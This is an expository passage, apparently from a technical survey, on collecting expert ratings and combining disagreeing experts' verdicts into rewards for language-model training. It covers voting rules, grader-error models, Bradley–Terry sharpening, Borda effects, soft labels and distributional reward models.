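GDPval's experts reached 71% agreement after all this preparation. The measure gives full credit when two graders reach the same verdict and half credit when one prefers a piece of work and the other calls a tie. Two people flipping coins would score 50%, so the experts were about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. They agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to distinguish from a professional's, so labels get noisier as the model improves.

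Each comparison took over an hour on average. At an assumed $100 an hour, 3,000 one-hour comparisons would cost $300,000. Graders averaged 109 minutes the first time they saw a task, and at that pace the comparisons would cost $545,000. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate $86 per review from median wages for each occupation, which would lower the total to $258,000, but they note that people this experienced usually cost more. If five experts each spent 109 minutes on every pair at $100 an hour, the total would be about $2.7 million.

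Three thousand labels are very few for reinforcement learning. The single pass in *DeepSeekMath* needed about 9.2 million scores, which would cost $920 million at an hour each and $100 an hour. Short answers cost much less to grade. The physicians in *CQA-Eval* spent about four minutes on a whole answer, so 3,000 ratings would take 200 hours and cost $20,000 at the same rate. But 9.2 million ratings would still cost around $61 million, and the developer would have to pay again for each new pass because the model would have written new answers.

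Bologna and colleagues found that ratings of three sentences per answer closely tracked ratings of six sentences, at about half the cost. Even at half the cost, 9.2 million scores would be too expensive, so developers mostly use expert labels to train or check a reward model or a model judge.

### Nine experts and their stated criteria

It would be cheaper still if experts could write down how they judge and a model could follow the instructions. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine professionals who had scored proposals from the patent competition on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. They then described their backgrounds, their criteria for each quality, and their reasoning on a few sample proposals.

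The researchers then tried to make Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, predict each expert's scores. Their main method was AlphaEdit, which makes targeted changes to a model's weights while trying to preserve the rest of its knowledge. They started with a few scored examples and the expert's background, then added the stated criteria, and then the reasoning. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model on each expert's past scores, which allows larger changes. The table gives the percentage of scores that the model matched exactly.

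| Expert | Unedited | Fine-tuned on scores | Edited: background | Edited: with criteria | Edited: with criteria and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8 | 34.2 | 33.8 | 35.8 | 35.4 |
| B | 23.2 | 43.5 | 31.9 | 29.0 | 26.1 |
| C | 2.3 | 29.1 | 23.3 | 20.9 | 23.3 |
| D | 9.4 | 45.9 | 20.3 | 20.3 | 15.6 |
| E | 17.5 | 21.5 | 22.8 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| F | 15.3 | 27.8 | 28.2 | 27.4 | 25.0 |
| G | 15.0 | 31.0 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 21.7 |
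| H | 14.4 | 32.8 | 34.4 | 31.1 | 26.7 |
| I | 14.3 | 33.7 | 38.6 | 34.3 | 25.7 |

Adding an expert's criteria made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine experts, and accuracy fell by an average of 3.2 points across all nine. When the expert's reasoning was added too, the average loss was 5.1 points. But most of the individual changes are tiny. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 43 to 148 scores per expert. If those sizes are right, the model made 17 fewer correct predictions overall with the criteria, out of about 725, and eight of those were for Expert G. The results don't suggest that the criteria helped, but they are only weak evidence that criteria do harm.

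Lin and colleagues suggest that expertise is partly tacit, meaning that experts rely on experience and trade-offs they can't fully put into words. Another possible explanation is that the editing failed. AlphaEdit belongs to a family of methods built mainly to change facts, such as who holds an office, and a model may not store a style of judgement the way it stores a fact.

Several results suggest that the editing was at fault. Fine-tuning matched 45.9% of Expert D's scores, against 20.3% for the edit with background, so the scores contained a pattern that the edit failed to capture. For five experts, though, the edit did slightly better than fine-tuning. The results for innovativeness are stronger evidence. Averaged over experts and numbers of edits, the edited model matched only 4% of those scores, while random guessing on a scale of five or six steps would match at least 16%. A model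 that far below chance is using the wrong part of the scale, which is a more basic failure than missing an expert's intuition.

The tacit explanation also predicts that qualities that require outside knowledge should be the hardest to imitate. Need and competitive advantage fit this prediction, but market size was among the easiest, at 34%.

*Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) provides better support for it. The study used the same kind of proposals but larger models, and put the information in the prompt instead of editing the weights. With only the common rubric, the models' agreement with the experts was near zero on many qualities. Showing a model an expert's own past scores usually helped more than showing it other experts' scores. On user need, for example, GPT-5 mini's agreement with the expert was 0.40 with the expert's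 own scores and 0.19 with other experts' scores, though there was no difference on innovativeness.

Past scores therefore carry information that a shared rubric lacks, but experts may be able to put that information into words. In one case, two versions of the judge described a proposal in much the same way, but one gave it a 2 for innovativeness and the other a 4. The expert had given it a 2, and a note such as "I rarely go above 3 for a known use" might have conveyed the difference. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) similarly finds that model judges fall short where a score seems to depend on conventions outside the text, such as comparing an essay with those of other language learners. The judges had not been told about these conventions, though they could have been.

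Longer instructions don't necessarily help. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested more detailed rubrics on three datasets, including HealthBench, and found no improvement in model judges' agreement with people. The extra detail didn't come from the people whose ratings the judges had to match, so the result is little evidence of what experts could have explained if asked.

The model's small size is another reason for caution. *InsightPro* (2026) had three experts score 72 research ideas without knowing which system had produced them. Scores from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correlated with the experts' scores at 0.59, about as well as the experts' scores correlated with each other (0.57), while a model with 27 billion parameters reached 0.43. A stronger model might therefore make better use of written criteria than the 8-billion-parameter Llama did. A direct test would collect criteria before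 any scoring and put them in a strong model's prompt, with and without scored examples. Until someone runs that test, the editing method is the more likely cause of most of the failure, and developers should collect both criteria and examples.

The timing of the questionnaire matters because experts may rationalise scores they have already given, and their standards change over time. When Lin and colleagues asked experts to score some proposals again after about three months, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so the true rate of change is very uncertain.

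Exact matching is a harsh test if experts often fail to reproduce their own scores. But this drift can't explain the edited model's larger errors. No expert's score moved by more than one point, while the model missed by two or more points 41.6% of the time.

### Asking only which answer is wrong

Some questions are too broad for any one specialist. A cardiologist who can't say what is causing a patient's chest pain may still be confident that it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy using only answers that rule something out.

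Suppose each question has K possible answers, exactly one of them correct, and each in a different specialist's field. The developer picks a specialist at random for each question and asks whether the correct answer is in their field. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, while a "no" rules out one option, and the developer then checks whether that option was the model's answer.

Let A be the model's accuracy, and let q be how often it picks the option that the specialist ruled out. When the model is right, it never picks a ruled-out option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of them. The chance of a match is then 1/(K − 1), so

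$$q=(1-A)\cdot\frac{1}{K-1}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad A=1-(K-1)\,q$$

If chest pain has five possible causes and each of five specialists can confirm or rule out one of them, about 1,250 consultations would produce 1,000 ruled-out options, since one specialist in five would say "yes". If the model picked the ruled-out option in 60 of those 1,000 cases, q, the share of such picks, is 0.06. The model's accuracy is then 1 − 4 × 0.06, or 76%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. Matching the precision of 1,000 known answers would take nearly 5,000 ruled-out options, because each one provides less information.

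The formula works only if every wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out. If specialists chose which option to reject, they might pick the most absurd one, which the model would almost never have chosen. The model's estimated accuracy would then approach 100%, however bad it was. Random assignment prevents this, but specialists can still reject the correct answer by mistake. If 2% of the rejections in the example were of the correct answer, the estimate would fall from 76% to about 70%.

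Yin and colleagues tested the method without real specialists, by generating rejections from questions with known answers. With 300 rejections, it estimated accuracy on a set of medical exam questions at 92.7%, the same as the accuracy on the full set. It did much worse on a task that involved sorting Japanese companies into 16 industries, where it estimated accuracy at 11% and ordinary labels gave 19%, because the formula multiplies any sampling error in q by 15.

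They also used these scores to guide an automatic search for better ways of combining model calls. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks, although the researchers reported whichever of two versions of the score had worked better. The signal is weak as a reward for single answers, because with five options it would fail to reject three out of four wrong answers.

The method makes up for gaps in each specialist's knowledge, but it needs one correct option and specialists whose fields don't overlap. The two cardiologists who disagree about the small lung clot work in the same field. They also have only two options, treating or watching, so ruling out one is the same as recommending the other.

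## Combining several experts' verdicts into one reward

When several specialists grade the same answer, a developer has to turn their verdicts into a single number. The simplest method is a majority vote, which works well if the question has a right answer and the graders make unrelated mistakes. Other methods weight the graders by skill, let them reconsider, or fit a reward model to all their choices at once. Each of these methods has a different problem when competent experts continue to disagree.

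### Majority vote

Suppose five graders each judge correctly 70% of the time whether an answer is sound, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

$$0.7^5+5(0.7^4)(0.3)+10(0.7^3)(0.3^2)=0.168+0.360+0.309=0.837$$

If five graders judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority verdict is right 83.7% of the time. Condorcet published the general result in 1785. If each member of a group is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each member is right less than half the time, a larger group does worse. Five graders who are each right 30% of the time produce a correct majority only 16.3% of the time.

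The calculation is valid only if there is a true answer. When two cardiologists differ over how much bleeding risk is worth accepting, it is meaningless to call either of them "right 70% of the time."

It also assumes that graders err independently, which is doubtful for people who attended the same schools and read the same guidelines. Suppose a common misconception affects a fifth of the questions. Each grader is right 30% of the time on those questions and 80% of the time on the rest. Each is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority of five is right only 78.6% of the time. Even a panel of thousands would be right only about 80% of the time, because it would be wrong on nearly every question the misconception affects.

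The margin of the vote matters too, and a reward based only on the majority verdict ignores it. Suppose each grader is right 70% of the time, the graders are independent, and sound and unsound answers are equally common. A unanimous panel of five is then right 98.6% of the time and a four-to-one majority 92.7%. A three-to-two majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single grader, because the two minority votes cancel two of the majority's three.

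### Estimating each grader's error rates

Majority vote counts a careless grader as much as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the right answers. Their examples came from medical records, and their method has four steps:

1. Guess the true verdict on each answer, usually by majority vote.
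2. Compare each grader with these guesses, and estimate how often the grader rejects sound answers and approves unsound ones.
3. Work out the probable verdicts again, giving more weight to graders with low error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formula for the third step, which in slightly different notation is

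$$P(y_i=k)\;\propto\;\pi_k\prod_{m}\theta_m(z_{im}\mid k)$$

Here y_i is the true verdict on answer i, and π_k is the share of all answers whose true verdict is k. Grader m's verdict on answer i is z_im, and θ_m(z|k) is the chance that this grader gives verdict z when the true verdict is k. In this formula, a grader who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are each right 60% of the time, if each grader is equally accurate on sound and unsound answers.

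The method beats majority vote when graders err in different ways, for example when one litigator overlooks deadlines and another approves almost everything. But it rates graders only by how well they agree with the others, so it can give low ratings to a minority whose judgment is sound.

Suppose five cardiologists grade 100 answers. They all approve 40 and all reject another 40. The remaining 20 recommend anticoagulants for a small isolated lung clot. Three of the cardiologists follow the guideline that generally supports treatment and approve all 20. The other two prefer monitoring and reject them. The algorithm begins with the majority's view, so it counts all 20 as sound. The three now have perfect records, while the two appear to have rejected 20 of 60 sound answers. On the next pass, the algorithm becomes certain that the 20 are sound, despite the three-to-two split, because by its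 count the three have never approved an unsound answer.

If a trial later showed that monitoring was better, the two would have been right. The algorithm selects the majority's version because it requires only 40 mistaken verdicts, while the minority's version requires 60. *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes a common way to score graders from these estimates, by averaging their accuracy over the possible verdicts. The three would score 1.00 and the two 0.83. Some projects then discard low scorers, as *DAiSEE* (2016) did with "bad annotators" of video clips. A strict cut-off would remove the minority's view from the data.

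An extension called GLAD also estimates how hard each answer is to judge, so it can attribute disagreement to a hard question instead of to bad graders. On the hardest questions, it gives every grader a 50% chance of being right. This is fairer to the minority, but it treats two considered positions as random guesses. Sorting answers into classes such as "sound" and "unsound" is a further simplification. *AGORA* (2026), which studies how to combine model judges, proves that if quality is a matter of degree, Dawid and Skene's method has an error that more data cannot remove.

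### Testing experts on known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, developed a method that measures experts against facts instead of against each other. In his *classical model*, experts first answer "seed" questions from their own field. The analyst already knows the answers to these questions or soon will. For each unknown quantity, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

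The analyst then gives each expert two scores. *Statistical accuracy* is the probability of seeing misses at least as bad as the expert's if the stated ranges were correct. For example, correct ranges should miss about two of 20 true values. If an expert's ranges miss eight, the chance that correct ranges would miss that many or more is about one in 2,400. (Cooke's test is somewhat finer because it also uses the middle estimates.) *Informativeness* rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be accurate by giving very wide ones. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if accuracy falls below a threshold.

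Analysts have used the method for volcanoes, nuclear safety and food poisoning, among other subjects. In 33 commissioned studies since 2006, 227 of 320 experts failed the accuracy test at the usual 5% level. Weighting experts by performance gave the best combined score in 26 of the studies, and weighting them equally did so in three. These comparisons are biased towards performance weights, because analysts used the same questions to set the weights and to test the result. But performance weights also did better when analysts tested them on separate questions. Asking experts to rate one another is no substitute for measuring their performance, since in the few studies that tried it, the ratings ran opposite to measured performance.

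A developer could use the same approach for litigators by having them estimate the outcomes of finished cases, then weighting their votes on new memos by how well they did. But the seed questions may test the wrong skill. The two litigators who prefer going to trial may know how a key witness behaves under cross-examination but be poor at estimating typical damages. The method would then give them little weight on the question they understand best. With only ten or so seed questions, luck also affects who passes.

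How much risk a client should accept is a question of values, so seed questions can't test it. Weighting experts' votes on it by forecasting skill would give the best forecasters extra influence over that choice.

### Letting experts reconsider

Structured deliberation, unlike weighting, gives experts a chance to change their verdicts. The best-known form is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and explain their answers. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts answer again. The process usually runs for a few rounds, until the answers stop changing.

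This suits disagreements caused by missing facts, such as an overlooked filing deadline. Anonymity also makes it harder for junior lawyers to defer to a senior partner.

But experts may move towards the middle simply because they can see where it is. Once they have read the summary, their verdicts are no longer independent, so five matching votes in the last round are weaker evidence than five in the first. A developer can ask everyone who changes a vote to name the fact or argument that persuaded them. Unexplained changes are more likely to be conformity. Cooke's method avoids the problem by not circulating individual answers, but then an expert who overlooked the deadline never hears about it.

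### From a 60% vote to a 98% policy

Developers often fit a reward model directly to the graders' comparisons without first settling on a verdict. They usually use the *Bradley–Terry model*, the formula given earlier for the chance that a grader prefers one answer to another. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that this formula assumes transitive preferences, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will tend to prefer A to C, and that this assumption fails in practice.

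The reward model fits the litigators' three-to-two vote for settling (Memo A) over going to trial (Memo B) best when the gap between the two scores is

$$r(A)-r(B)=\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx 0.405$$

Putting this gap into the solution of the training objective, in which β is the price of moving away from the starting model, gives the behaviour of the ideal policy:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

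If the starting model writes the two memos equally often, training with β = 1 produces a policy that writes Memo A 60% of the time. Training with β = 0.1 raises the ratio of 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, so the policy writes Memo A 98% of the time.

| Experts preferring A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 73% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% | 99.996% |
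| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | above 99.9999% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which derives the general formula, reports that developers usually choose β between 0.01 and 0.1. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. When a narrow majority of experts prefers one answer, a model trained at these settings gives that answer almost every time, and a client who reads the memo can't tell that two litigators in five would have advised the opposite.

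This sharpening works like a majority vote, so it is useful when the minority is mistaken. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in a widely used dataset from Anthropic, and that researchers attribute much of this to random error, which a model shouldn't learn. But the same β applies to both careless mistakes and lasting differences of opinion.

Setting β to 1 may not improve legal advice. Of 100 clients in the same position, chance would determine which 60 got a memo telling them to settle and which 40 got one telling them to fight.

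The 60% figure also assumes that the starting model is equally likely to write either memo. If it writes Memo B 99% of the time, training with β = 1 raises Memo A only from 1% to 1.5%, even though most of the experts prefer it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse" and reports it in two small language models. Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into one term that keeps the policy close to the starting model and another that keeps its answers varied. This can bring the policy closer to the vote shares, but they got the best results with a setting between the usual one and full proportionality.

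The same votes from the litigators can also produce different results depending on how the developer turns them into rewards. With β = 0.1 and both memos equally likely at the start, using the vote shares (0.6 and 0.4) as rewards would raise the probability of Memo A to 88%. The Bradley–Terry scores raise it to 98%, and giving the majority's choice 1 and the other memo 0 would raise it to 99.995%.

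### Reward models and the Borda count

With more than two answers, the reward model may not favour the majority's choice. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied training data that leaves out something that affects the graders' choices, such as who the grader was, what they knew or which instructions they followed. They proved that with this *hidden context* missing, the Bradley–Terry method ranks answers by a voting rule called the *Borda count*.

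In a Borda count, each voter ranks the options, and an option earns one point for every option ranked below it. Suppose the model also writes Memo C, which recommends going to trial but argues the case badly. The three litigators who favour settling rank the memos A, B, C. The two who favour trial rank them B, C, A, because they care more about which course a memo recommends than how well it argues.

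| | Points from three litigators | Points from two litigators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo A (settle) | 2 each | 0 each | 6 |
| Memo B (trial) | 1 each | 2 each | 7 |
| Memo C (trial, badly argued) | 0 each | 1 each | 2 |

Memo B wins, although three of the five litigators prefer Memo A to it.

The reward model reaches the same ranking because of how it fits the data. At the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate:

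$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{z}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{z}P(y\succ z)$$

The sums run over the n answers compared with y, and P(y ≻ z) is the share of graders who prefer y to z. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answer with the highest actual average gets the highest score. Memo A wins 60% of its comparisons with each other memo, so its average is 60%. Memo B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and 100% with C, so its average is 70%.

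If the litigators compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting score for Memo B is about 0.31 higher than the score for Memo A. A policy that starts with all three memos equally likely and trains with β = 0.1 then writes Memo B about 95% of the time. If the same litigators had compared only A and B, the policy would have written Memo A 98% of the time, so adding a bad third memo reversed the policy's advice even though the final policy almost never writes that memo.

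Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, produced this reversal in a real model. They trained a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 artificial comparisons from a population with the same pattern of preferences. Given two colours, the model learned to name the majority's choice almost every time. When the researchers added a third, it switched almost completely to the colour that the majority had rejected. One-word answers are much simpler than legal memos, and the voters were simulated, but the experiment shows that ordinary training can follow the theory closely.

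The Borda result is defensible. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the rule favours answers acceptable to many people over answers that some love and others hate. Two litigators rank Memo A last, and none ranks Memo B last. A cautious firm might reasonably prefer B, but the rule can also reward bland answers.

The defence is weaker when the result depends on which answers the model happened to write. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, and adding near-copies can change the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives an answer less weight when many others are similar to it. The developer then has to decide what counts as similar, and two memos that differ only in one filing deadline may look almost identical.

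Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most users come from wealthy families and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, but the few who need the grant benefit enormously from hearing about it. Training on comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, even if mentioning it would do more good overall. The researchers prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. However, the reward model does rank answers by average benefit when hidden differences add the same kind of random variation to every answer. Training on comparisons is therefore safer when experts disagree because of random slips than when they disagree because of lasting differences between groups.

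A Borda count also rewards graders who misreport their rankings. If two of the three litigators who favour settling falsely put Memo B last, its total falls from seven to five, and Memo A wins with six. Graders paid by the hour may have little reason to do this, but a doctor who feels strongly about a disputed treatment might. One way to remove the incentive is to pick a grader at random and follow that person's ranking, because a false ranking could then only hurt the grader who gave it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies this rule, called random dictatorship, as its main example of a method that resists manipulation. With these litigators, it would choose Memo A 60% of the time and Memo B 40%.

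### Criticism from social choice theory

*Social choice theory* is the mathematical study of how groups combine individual preferences. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies its most famous result, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, to learning from human feedback. The theorem concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Arrow proved that if such a rule respects unanimous preferences, and its ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two, then it must copy one person's ranking every time.

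The theorem shows that developers have to give something up, but not what. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) respond in *Differential Voting* by designing training formulas that imitate voting rules other than the Borda count, so that developers can choose a rule openly instead of using one by default.

A more surprising criticism is that a reward model, unlike a Borda count, can rank an answer below one that every grader considers worse. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proved this for reward models that score an answer by adding up weighted features. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extended the result to more flexible models, including simple neural networks of any fixed width.

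One explanation involves a single grader who cares mostly about accuracy and slightly about clarity. The grader compares three answers. One is much clearer than the other two, which are nearly the same except that one is slightly more accurate and slightly less clear. The grader prefers the more accurate of those two. Two of the three comparisons involve the large gap in clarity, so if the reward model can give only limited total weight to its features, it fits those two comparisons best by putting nearly all the weight on clarity. It then ranks the two similar answers in the wrong order. When graders disagree, their opposing votes can limit the weights in a similar way.

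These proofs show that such errors are possible, not that they are common, and the researchers built the examples to make the models fail. Hollender and Kraiczy also found that the choice of data can partly remedy the problem. If comparisons differ equally often in every direction and by the same amount, an additive reward model respects unanimous preferences under suitable assumptions, though it can still contradict a majority.

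### Replies to the critics

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why training on human feedback works so well if it breaks so many rules of voting theory. They argue that it works because usually only one person labels each comparison, so each pair of answers has a clear winner in the data instead of a vote share. An answer's average win rate is then the share of its comparisons that it won, so an answer that beat all the others must rank first.

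This guarantee covers the labels in the dataset, which may not match the panel's views. Suppose a randomly chosen litigator labels each pair of the three memos. Memo A wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, and Memo B wins both 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, each memo wins once. Memo A, the majority's favourite, is therefore slightly less likely than Memo B to win both comparisons.

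For panels, Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. This produces the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. Memo A wins two, Memo B one and Memo C none, so the bad memo no longer changes the result. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects already prepare their labels this way. But a three-to-two vote and a unanimous one now give the reward model the same label. Fitting the model therefore no longer keeps the gap between A and B at 0.405, but widens it until some other part of the training stops it.

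Majority votes can also form a cycle. Suppose one litigator ranks settlement first, trial second and mediation third, another ranks them trial, mediation, settlement, and a third ranks them mediation, settlement, trial. Settlement then beats trial, trial beats mediation, and mediation beats settlement, each by two votes to one. No set of scores can represent this, because each option would need a higher score than the one it beats. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend *maximal lotteries*, which assign probabilities to the answers so that no other assignment would beat them in a majority vote. In this example, each answer gets a probability of one third. In the researchers' colour experiment, their method came close to this result, while standard training settled on one colour arbitrarily.

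Maximal lotteries don't help with the original two memos. Memo A beats Memo B by three votes to two, so it gets a probability of 100%, and the two votes for Memo B have no effect on the result. Any rule that reliably follows the majority will also ignore a large minority in this way.

Better data may help more than a better voting rule. Halpern and colleagues point out that with only one anonymous comparison per grader, a developer cannot tell a panel of people who barely care from one split between two strong, opposite views. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons from each grader are enough to identify the kinds of graders on a panel. A developer with a panel of litigators can collect many more than two from each, and can link them if the records show who gave each verdict. The developer could then also check whether the same two litigators favour trial whenever the law is unsettled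 or the dissenters change from case to case.

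## Training a model to represent the disagreement

A developer can teach the model that about three litigators in five would settle, rather than reduce the three-to-two vote to a single verdict. Researchers have built this information into training labels, reward models, and rewards for what the finished model tells its user. Much of the evidence comes from crowd workers judging photographs or social media comments, but some studies have used judges' votes and medical specialists' readings.

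### Vote shares as training targets

The simplest method changes only the labels used to train a classifier, a model that assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of verdicts. Developers usually keep the majority's verdict and train the classifier to give it a probability of 1. With *soft labels*, they train it to reproduce the vote shares. The input is the case, the output is a probability for each verdict, and training reduces the cross-entropy loss

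$$H(p,q)=-\sum_c p_c\log q_c$$

where p_c is the share of experts who chose verdict c and q_c is the model's probability for it. For the litigators' vote, the loss is 0.67 if the model gives settling a probability of 60%, and 1.58 if it gives 98%. No other probability has a lower loss than 60%.

The developer can also train on one randomly drawn vote at a time. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows that this has the same objective on average, although the training steps are noisier for cases where the annotators disagree.

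*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared training on soft labels with training on majority labels, using three sets of crowd judgments. With soft labels, accuracy stayed about the same for ambiguous photographs and for the politeness of messages, but rose from 51.8% to 55.3% for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the vote shares and the model's probabilities fell by 32% for the photographs, 16% for politeness and 13% for the sentences. The paper gives 32% as the average, but these three figures average about 20%.

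Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025) found a larger benefit in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*. They recruited 54 pathologists from ten countries. For each of 1,015 tissue images, three of the pathologists marked features such as poorly formed glands. Each feature belongs to one of three grades of aggressiveness, so the researchers could train models on the features and test them on the grades. On a scale where 1 means perfect overlap with the pathologists' markings, a model trained on soft labels scored 0.625 and one trained on majority labels scored 0.168.

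When the researchers trained models directly on the grades, which the pathologists mostly agreed on, soft labels and majority labels performed about equally well. This suggests that soft labels help most where experts disagree. But about 14% of the tissue area had no majority label for its features, so the researchers could not use it to train the majority-label models. Some of the benefit of soft labels may therefore come from having more training data.

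Models trained on soft labels still did poorly on the rarest findings, such as comedonecrosis, a pattern of dead cells inside tumour glands. Comedonecrosis matters for judging a patient's risk, but usually only one pathologist in three had marked it. The final models gave it some probability but never ranked it first, so a display showing only the most likely feature would omit it.

In law, soft labels have helped much less. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, trained a small language model to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights from the facts of each case. On 112 split decisions, the model's probabilities differed from the judges' vote shares by an average of 41.0 percentage points with ordinary labels and 40.7 with soft labels. With soft labels, its score for predicting the outcome of those decisions fell from 54 to 46 on a scale of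 0 to 100.

The court's votes contained little disagreement for the model to learn from. Judges divided on only about 7% of the alleged violations, and in about 60% of the split votes by seven-judge panels, only one judge dissented. The model was also far weaker than current ones, so repeating the experiment with a current model might give a different result.

### Reward models with a range of scores

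A legal memo can't be reduced to a few fixed verdicts, so training a model to write one requires a reward model that can score any text. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. The input is the usual set of comparisons. In the simpler version, the output for each answer is a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, and the loss when a grader prefers answer a to answer b is

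$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The loss is small when the gap between the means is large compared with the combined spread.

The reward model has to learn the spread from many comparisons, because a single divided vote is consistent with many different spreads. For example, a gap of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 predicts a 60% vote for Memo A, and so does a gap of 2.5 with a combined spread of 10. The formula also treats the two memos' scores as independent, although the litigators who like Memo A most may be the ones who most dislike Memo B.

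Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on comparisons from two groups of raters. One group chose the more helpful reply and the other the less harmful one, but the training data did not show which instruction each rater had followed. The researchers then tested the reward models on pairs of replies to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply in 25% of pairs. A distributional model preferred it in 13% when the researchers judged each reply by the first percentile of its range of scores. Accuracy in judging ordinary helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

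When the researchers used the mean of the same distributions, the model preferred the harmful reply in 32% of pairs, more often than the ordinary model did. The improvement therefore came from penalising answers with a wide range of scores.

A model's predicted distribution of scores does not necessarily match human disagreement. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) compared predicted distributions with repeated human ratings and found that the predicted distributions had several peaks more often when people disagreed more. *Z-Reward* (2026), which scores AI-generated images, treats its distribution as the model's uncertainty about the right score, not as a record of how annotators voted. Developers can check whether a distribution reflects human disagreement only if several people have rated the same answers.

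Reinforcement learning still needs one number for each answer. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give a formula for a cautious choice:

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The result is close to the mean score when β is large and close to the worst score when β is small. Suppose three litigators give Memo A a score of 1 and two give it 0, while all five give a noncommittal memo 0.5. The mean favours Memo A by 0.6 to 0.5. At β = 0.1, the cautious reward is 0.09 for Memo A and 0.5 for the noncommittal memo.

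This caution makes sense if the two low scores reflect a missed deadline. But if the litigators differ only about how much risk is acceptable, the caution trains the model to write useless memos that nobody objects to.

### Choosing a jury

Another method predicts each grader's rating separately, so that the developer can decide later whose ratings should count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) gave their model the text, the grader's identity, and facts about the grader such as age and politics. They trained it to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. The developer then describes a jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each one, and reports the median of those averages.

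The researchers used 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. The model's average error in predicting one person's rating was 0.61, compared with 0.90 for a model that did not use the rater's identity. A version given only the rater's demographic groups had an error of 0.81, so group membership accounted for about a third of the improvement. Juries designed by online moderators changed 14% of the classifications.

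A hospital could use the same method to simulate a panel of cardiologists, haematologists and general practitioners in chosen proportions. But individual experts are hard to predict from limited data. Gordon and colleagues could use data from thousands of other raters to help predict each one. When Lin and colleagues tried to imitate how nine technology specialists scored business proposals, no method exactly matched more than 46% of any specialist's scores.

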